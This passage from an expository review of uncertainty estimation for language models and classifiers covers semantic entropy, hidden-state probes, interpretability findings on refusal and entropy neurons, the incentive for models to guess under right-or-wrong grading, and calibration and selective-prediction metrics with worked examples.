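Letting a model decline to answer doesn't always help either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each answer alone would have looked confident, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was uncertain.

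### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it more widely in *Nature* the following year. The method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, usually ten, and choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the answers can differ.
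2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other when read with the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. A fuller version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting performs about as well. Counting also works for models that return only text.

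Suppose a model is asked ten times where a composer was born, and it answers Vienna six times, Prague three times and Graz once. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits to the entropy, which totals about 1.3 bits. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer in ten different wordings | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
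| Groups of 6, 3 and 1, with every answer worded differently | 3.32 bits | 1.30 bits |
| One wrong answer, ten times in the same words | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Semantic entropy can distinguish the first two cases, but entropy over wordings cannot. Neither detects the error in the third. An ensemble likewise misses a mistake that all its members make. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This definition excludes a common misconception that the model learned from its training data.

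Their main experiment tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and school mathematics. Some of these datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question they generated one answer with little randomness, which they treated as the model's real answer, and ten more to calculate the entropy. They then tested how well each method predicted whether the real answer was wrong.

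They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy over token sequences 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states 0.687. Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors, and the wrong answers included some of these, so its higher score suggests that a large share of these models' mistakes were arbitrary.

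The grouping step can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user wants to know.

Longer texts contain many claims, and a new sample may cover different ones, so each claim has to be checked separately. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The average semantic entropy over these questions predicted false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, once the most doubtful 20%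 of claims had been discarded, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

### Semantic entropy on newer models

These results are for models from 2023, and the ranking may differ for current ones. P(True) seemed to improve with model size in that experiment, so larger models may narrow the gap.

Two small tests by Kalai and colleagues in 2025 show what repeated sampling can catch in a newer model and what it can miss. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which have a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers. The researchers also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct number is 1. With only two distinct answers, the entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, which is less than in the birthplace example, where six of the ten answers might have been right. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning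 first, counts letters reliably. The errors evidently came from a weakness in how V3 handled the task, and more samples from V3 would not have corrected them.

Later work on semantic entropy has mostly tried to reduce the computation it needs or to extend the method. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by its maximum, so that the 6, 3 and 1 example scores 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. It interprets low scores as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, which is too generous because ten identical wrong answers also score 0. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the related objection that a model can be statistically confident in an invalid explanation.

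*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy to individual claims. It draws 25 responses to the same prompt, uses another model to judge whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and calculates the entropy over these three verdicts. The entropy measures only how much the responses disagree, so it is 0 both when all 25 support the claim and when all 25 contradict it. Anyone using this version should also check which verdict is most common.

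### Probes on hidden states

Sampling five to ten extra answers takes five to ten times as much compute as answering once. The model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, may contain a signal of uncertainty that takes less compute to obtain. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An accuracy probe learns to predict whether an answer is correct from examples that people have marked right or wrong.

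In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each training question, they generated one answer and stored a hidden state from it. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe was trained to predict this label from the hidden state, which didn't require knowing the correct answers. In use, the probe needs only one answer. A version that uses the hidden state at the last token of the question can flag likely high semantic entropy before the model answers.

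The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings and usually low entropy, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

Semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes predicted wrong answers about equally well on datasets they had trained on. On datasets left out of training, semantic entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points higher (on a scale of 100), although they did not match full semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which topics a model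 handles well, a pattern that can fail on new topics, whereas semantic entropy is a property of the model itself.

Probes therefore generalise only partly to new topics. Four question-answering datasets are also a narrow test, and moving from trivia to biomedicine is a small change compared with moving from short questions to legal drafting or computer code. Semantic entropy probes may also miss consistent errors, because they are trained to predict a score that is low for such errors. An accuracy probe can learn to recognise these errors if its labels include them, so it may be the better choice for a fixed task with many marked answers.

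A successful probe shows that hidden states correlate with uncertainty, but it does not show that the model uses this information when it answers. Kossen and colleagues changed the input by adding to each trivia question a passage that contained the answer. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too. This makes it less likely that the probe relied only on superficial features of the questions. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state itself.

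### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues did this for a narrower signal, whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to concepts a person can identify.

The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 on facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then searched for features that were active on only one group across all four types of name. The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers. One "unknown" feature responded to two invented names, "Michael Joordan" and the Beatles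 song "Turquoise Submarine".

They tested for a causal effect by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model processes a question. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly. In one case, the model normally declined to answer a question about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown but invented an answer when steered.

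These interventions provide good evidence that the features influence refusal, because they were compared with steering by ten randomly chosen features. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden states themselves, so the results show the features' effects under strong steering, and their normal influence may be much smaller. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

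Attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, are part of the mechanism. Some heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The feature thus affects whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

The same paper also reports that, among questions a chat version of Gemma answered, one feature's activity differed before right and wrong answers and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, this feature responded to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The link between the feature and errors is only a correlation, and the researchers did not show that changing the feature would prevent errors.

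Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar subjects suppress this circuit and allow an answer. The mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Familiarity then suppresses the refusal, and the model invents an answer. This would explain why a chatbot might decline to discuss an obscure person but give false details about a famous one.

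Steering again provides the causal evidence. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but began to invent an answer when the researchers injected signals of familiarity into the model. This shows that false familiarity can produce a hallucination, but not how many of the hallucinations users see arise this way. Like distance from the training data, a familiarity signal is also a poor measure of uncertainty about a particular fact.

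### Neurons that adjust confidence

Other components change a model's confidence in its next token without changing which token it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons (individual units in a network) in the final layer of several models. Some, called entropy neurons, have large output weights but lengthen the hidden state in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score. Just before the model computes the scores, a normalisation step divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so lengthening the hidden state shrinks the scores of all tokens.

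Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The model converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding, with an entropy of 0.64 bits. If an entropy neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits. The first token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

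Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small by fixing neurons at their average activity and measuring how much the model's loss changed, first normally and then with the divisor in the normalisation step held constant. The two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons much of the effect disappeared when the divisor could not change, so these neurons do act through normalisation. They also found entropy neurons in larger models with up to 7 billion weights.

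They then gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's predictions become very confident during the copy because it can repeat what it has already seen. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented large losses on confident wrong ones.

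Both experiments are causal interventions. A model's less confident predictions also lie closer to the overall token frequencies in its training data, but this finding is a correlation. Stolfo and colleagues followed it up by fixing the activity of individual neurons, and identified some that move the predictions towards or away from those frequencies. These neurons adjust token probabilities, which reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, so none of this shows whether a finished answer is true.

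### Does grading reward guessing?

Even a model with a good internal signal of uncertainty may answer when it should decline, if its training favours answering. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, argue that standard tests encourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats declining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

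Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can answer 600 correctly and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the other 400. The first declines to answer those 400, so it scores 600 points and makes no errors. The second guesses and ranks higher, with about 680 points, despite making about 320 errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give only right-or-wrong marks, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination.

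Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score falls to about 360, while the cautious model keeps its 600.

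The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The step from how tests are scored to how models behave is weaker, because the paper proves which response scores best but doesn't train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results. GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, which fits the argument, but that training changed many things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

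Grading also can't be the original cause of hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends this result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because it can't infer a birthday it hasn't learned from other data. The argument about grading is about why later training fails to remove these errors.

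Developers can also train models to decline questions even when tests reward guessing, so that incentive does not fully determine what developers do. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's training because they improved its factual accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline unfamiliar questions by default. Kalai and colleagues could answer that such models still lose points on most leaderboards, which discourages caution at companies that want to rank first.

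A best guess is often useful, which is another argument for right-or-wrong marking. A programmer may prefer a fix with a 30% chance of working to no fix, since running the tests will show whether it works. The proposal allows for this, because the target can be set to $t = 0$ to request a guess. But stated targets cannot cover everything users care about. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" do not distinguish errors by severity or account for partly hedged answers. They add that giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves its expected score when the search finds nothing.

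*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the argument and extends it to training. It argues that if the system that scores outputs during training favours long and confident answers, the model will learn to make up detailed answers, and that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. This is a plausible way for grading to affect behaviour, and a more direct one than leaderboards, but it too needs to be tested with an experiment that changes only the scoring.

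Confidence targets also depend on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 95% sure of a false answer will give it even at a target of 0.9 and lose nine points. Stating the penalty in the test's instructions doesn't correct the mistaken belief. Kalai and colleagues propose checking the model's confidence by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. At a target of 0.9, for example, answers the model is just over 90% sure of should be right about 90% of the time.

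## Checking whether uncertainty estimates are right

Developers test both predictions and uncertainty estimates on held-out data, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin guesses right only half the time, but their 50% estimate is exactly right. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767, but its uncertainty scores were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.584).

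A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If it rains after a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, the forecast may still have been good. The checks therefore use groups of predictions.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

To check a model's uncertainty estimates, a developer sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and computes the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident.

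Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, and 65 of them are right, which puts its point 15 percentage points below the diagonal. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated model's accuracy in that bin would have a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. With ten predictions in the bin, the standard deviation would be about 13 percentage points, and a gap of 15 could easily be due to chance.

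Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. If the bin above makes up 10% of the predictions, another 60% have a gap of 5 points, and the remaining 30% have a gap of 2, the ECE is 1.5 + 3 + 0.6 = 5.1 points.

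The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 predictions right at 82% confidence and 98 of 100 right at 88%. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises the ECE to 10 percentage points.

Narrow bins, by contrast, hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 3 percentage points in a bin of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, and about 6 points in a bin of 25. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warned that a biased estimate of calibration error can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises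 the bias, both for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases.

Better estimators reduce the problem but cannot remove it. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that estimating the true calibration error with guaranteed accuracy requires assumptions. They propose comparing cases with neighbouring predicted probabilities instead of using bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data and measure how much it improves a score on the rest. An imperfect correction removes only part of the calibration error, so the estimate is too low on average.

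A comparison of estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers used simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. Many of these classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true error of 1.2 points, which makes the error hard to estimate by any method. A difference of a point or two between published ECE values is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated.

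ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Research in 2017 found deep networks systematically overconfident, but this is no longer true of all of them. In *Leveraging Calibrated Uncertainty Estimates for Biomedical Applications*, Buettner reports a re-evaluation of more than 1,000 vision models in which large-scale pretraining and heavily altering training images led to increasing underconfidence. He also warns that correcting underconfidence on familiar data can worsen overconfidence under distribution shift.

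### Coverage, histograms and spread

For forecasts of a number, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If a model gives a 90% range on each of 1,000 days, about 900 outcomes should fall inside, with a standard deviation of about 9 if the days are independent. Neighbouring days usually resemble each other, so the count varies more than that. Counting the misses on each side also helps. If all 100 misses lie above the range, the coverage is right but the ranges are too low.

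The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole predictive distribution. Each case's PIT value is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred, $u = F(y)$, where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $y$ is the outcome. For a Gaussian forecast with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2 degrees, an outcome of 23 degrees has a PIT value of 0.93. If the forecasts are right, PIT values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

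When the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, about 41% of PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the outcomes are usually higher than forecast, the values pile up near 1.

A third check compares an ensemble's spread with its actual errors. In weather forecasting, each of the $M$ members is a possible outcome. If the truth behaves like one more member drawn from the same distribution, with variance $v$, the error of the ensemble mean has two sources. The truth varies around the distribution's mean with variance $v$, and the average of the members varies around it with variance $v/M$. Hence

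$$\text{mean squared error} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) v .$$

If an ensemble has five members with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, its typical error should be about 2.2 degrees. If the typical error is 4 degrees, the ensemble is far too narrow. For an ensemble of neural networks, one compares the error with the total variance, because disagreement between members does not include the noise.

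The comparison is more informative when the developer groups the cases by spread and repeats the comparison within each group. An ensemble might have the right spread on average even though its errors are no larger on days when the spread is wide. In that case, the spread doesn't help the developer tell which forecasts to doubt.

Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024), in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, divide each error by the uncertainty stated for that case, $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$. Over many cases, $z$ should have mean 0 and variance 1, but it need not be Gaussian. A variance above 1 means the model underestimates its errors. They tested this on simulations of the forces on a ship in heavy seas and of waves that occasionally build into extreme peaks.

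A plain ensemble underestimated its errors on the noisy ship data, as expected, since its members did not estimate noise. Ensembles whose members did estimate it were well calibrated. On a version of the wave problem with 20 input variables, a Gaussian process had large errors, but its uncertainty estimates matched them. A dropout network performed best but underestimated its largest errors. This is a serious fault for a designer who needs to know how wrong a forecast of a dangerous wave could be.

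### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 300 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution of temperatures gets a flat PIT histogram.

What this forecaster lacks is sharpness, the narrowness or decisiveness of the predictions. Sharpness is no merit by itself, since anyone can state 0% or 100%. A proper scoring rule takes account of both calibration and sharpness, and its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. The best-known example for yes-or-no events is the Brier score,

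$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the score it expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The absolute error $|p-y|$ lacks this property. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration.

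Another proper scoring rule is the log score, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This is the same negative log-likelihood that developers use as a training loss.

The table compares the forecaster who always says 30% with two others. The second forecaster says 90% on 250 days, of which 225 are rainy, and 10% on the other 750, of which 75 are rainy. The third divides the days the same way but says 100% and 0%.

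| Forecasts of rain | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% or 10% | 0 points | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 100% or 0% | 10 points | 0.10 | infinite |

The third forecaster has the worst calibration but a Brier score less than half that of the forecaster who always says 30%. *VOLTA* (2026) gives the standard decomposition that explains this,

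$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty here is the difficulty of the data, which is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ for all three. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, and reliability is a squared calibration error. The second forecaster has a resolution of 0.12 and a reliability term of 0, for a score of $0.21 - 0.12 + 0 = 0.09$. The third has the same resolution but a reliability term of 0.01. Always saying 30% gives zero for both resolution and reliability.

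The log score and the Brier score differ most when an event happens that the forecast gave a probability of zero. The log score's penalty is then infinite, while the Brier score's is only 1. The log score suits applications where calling a possible event impossible would be disastrous, but a single case can dominate its average.

For a forecast of a number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

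$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ equals 1 when $z$ is at least the outcome $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is easy to compute for an ensemble. Suppose the members predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 21. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The average distance between two draws is 1.78, including pairs in which the same member is drawn twice. Subtracting half of that, 0.89, from 1.67 gives a CRPS of 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20 degrees would score 1, its absolute error, and an ensemble of 10, 20 and 30 degrees would score 2.56 because it is too wide.

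Scores depend on how hard the cases are, so models can be compared only on the same test data. An average score over ordinary cases is also a poor measure of performance on rare ones, so statisticians have developed scores restricted to extremes.

### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

A developer looking for a model's errors needs a score that ranks wrong answers first. AUROC measures how well a score does this, and it depends only on the order of the cases. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because a language model's stated confidence may rank its answers well even if the numbers are on the wrong scale. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

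Developers use a selective prediction curve to see how many errors remain after the model declines its most doubtful cases, which AUROC does not show. The curve plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. Researchers call this share coverage, which is different from the coverage of a range.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, and when ranked from most to least confident, the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong.

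| Share answered | Error rate, model's order | Error rate, ideal order | Expected error rate, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies such curves to identifying molecules and uses the flat line for random order as its baseline. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, instead measure the distance from the ideal curve. If a model with overall accuracy $a$ answered cases in the ideal order, it would make no errors until the share answered exceeded $a$. Real models usually fall short of this, partly because some cases are ambiguous and no score could identify the errors among them in advance.

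The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts too much weight on a few confident errors. In the example, the error rate averaged over the ten possible cutoffs is 0.12. If the wrong answer in fifth place moves to first, the average rises to 0.32, because that error is the only answer accepted at the first cutoff, half of those accepted at the second, and so on. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including those the model declined, so the average rises only from 0.09 to 0.13.

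A comparison of thirteen confidence scores on six image datasets found that switching between the two measures changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC favoured a dropout method over one with better accuracy and better ranking because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Developers would do well to inspect a method's confident mistakes by hand before rejecting it for them.

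### When the measures disagree

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight uncertainty methods on twelve models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The 1,680 questions were split equally among eight types of image. The table shows the results for Molmo-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights, ordered by AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning.

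| Uncertainty score | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE in points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen letter | 59.8 | 34.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 55.8 | 41.9 |
| Disagreement with the majority answer | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Distance of answers' embeddings from their centre | 55.0 | 10.8 |
| Variance of answers' embeddings | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| Average token probability | 51.3 | 11.9 |
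| Entropy of the sampled answers' probabilities | 51.3 | 14.4 |
| Lowest token probability | 49.7 | 15.8 |

The three methods that ranked errors best were also the three worst calibrated. Molmo-72B is an extreme case, since it answered only 35% of the questions correctly and no method ranked its errors well. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model tested, the probability of the chosen letter had by far the best AUROC (72.0), and its ECE of 20.5 points was close to the best value of 19.7.

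Other comparisons also find that different methods do best on the two measures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected about 347,000 answers from six models that write out their reasoning. Classifiers that used this text had the highest AUROC, 0.672, while methods that also modelled the structure of the reasoning had the lowest ECE, 14.8 points. Which method does best on each measure can also depend on the model. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), the method that ranked errors best on Qwen models was the best calibrated on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the best calibrated method on Qwen models ranked errors best on DeepSeek-V3.2.

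Rescaling a model's confidence can improve calibration without improving selective prediction, because it can leave the order of the cases unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common repair, divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. With more than two classes this can change the order slightly, but Rabanser and Papernot found little effect on selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that, for a small network that identifies car models, temperature scaling cut ECE from 11.0 to 2.5 points, while the gap to the ideal selective prediction curve went from 0.176 to 0.177. A deep ensemble reached the same ECE and also reduced the gap to 0.159, because averaging several networks reorders the cases.

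A developer with held-out data can therefore choose a method by how well it ranks errors and correct the scale of its estimates afterwards. Rabanser and Papernot advise against doing this by replacing all confidences in a bin with one value, since the resulting ties erase the order within the bin. If a decision depends on the probability itself, as when a doctor weighs the risk of a disease against the risk of surgery, calibration matters as much as ranking.

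Even a good ranking helps only if someone can act on it. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this as a separate test of whether a particular action on the selected cases improves the final decisions. For example, sending doubtful cases to a second model does not help if that model makes the same mistakes.

### Calibration within subgroups

All these measures are averages, so they can hide opposite errors in different groups, just as the overall coverage of conformal ranges can hide misses on stormy days. Suppose a diagnostic model assigns 80% confidence to its diagnosis for each of 1,000 patients and is right for 800 of them. If it is right for 738 of the 900 adults (82%) and 62 of the 100 children (62%), it is underconfident by 2 points for adults and overconfident by 18 points for children. A reliability diagram for all 1,000 patients would not show this, because they all fall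 in the same bin.

The remedy is to repeat the checks for each group that matters, such as each hospital, age group or type of image. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) defines a separate calibration error for each class, which can reveal when the probabilities for a rare disease are wrong even though the average looks good. Fazla and colleagues found that both calibration and the ranking of errors were worse on the types of medical image where accuracy was lowest, which is where doctors would most need reliable estimates.

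Calibration is hard to check this way in small groups. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* reports an ECE of 36.5 points for a Bosnian subset of its data, compared with 3 to 10 points elsewhere, but rightly draws no conclusion from it because the subset had only 15 cases. If 15 predictions at about 70% confidence each fell in a bin of their own, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 42 points, because each outcome differs from 70% by either 30 or 70 points. For a small group, it is better to compare the average confidence with the overall accuracy and state the margin of error, which for 15 cases is about 20 points either way.

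Developers also can't list every group in advance. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. Rabanser and Papernot describe a test for it based on a result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025). The developer trains a second model to predict, from the input, whether the first model's answer is right. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence is wrong on some kinds of input, even if nobody has identified them yet.

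## Using uncertainty to find where a model is weak

Once a developer has checked an uncertainty score, it can help to locate the inputs that a model handles badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out cases with known outcomes, and record an uncertainty score and an error for each case.
2. Choose a cutoff, flag the cases above it, and count the right and wrong answers among flagged and unflagged cases.
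3. Look for traits that the flagged cases share, such as a hospital, a season or a type of camera.
4. Choose a remedy for each group according to the kind of uncertainty that dominates in it.

Suppose a model names the bird in each of 10,000 held-out photographs and gets 800 wrong. The developer flags the 1,000 most uncertain answers, and 500 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
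| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |

Half of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 8% overall, so the score helps find errors. But the 9,000 unflagged photographs contain another 300 errors, more than a third of the total.

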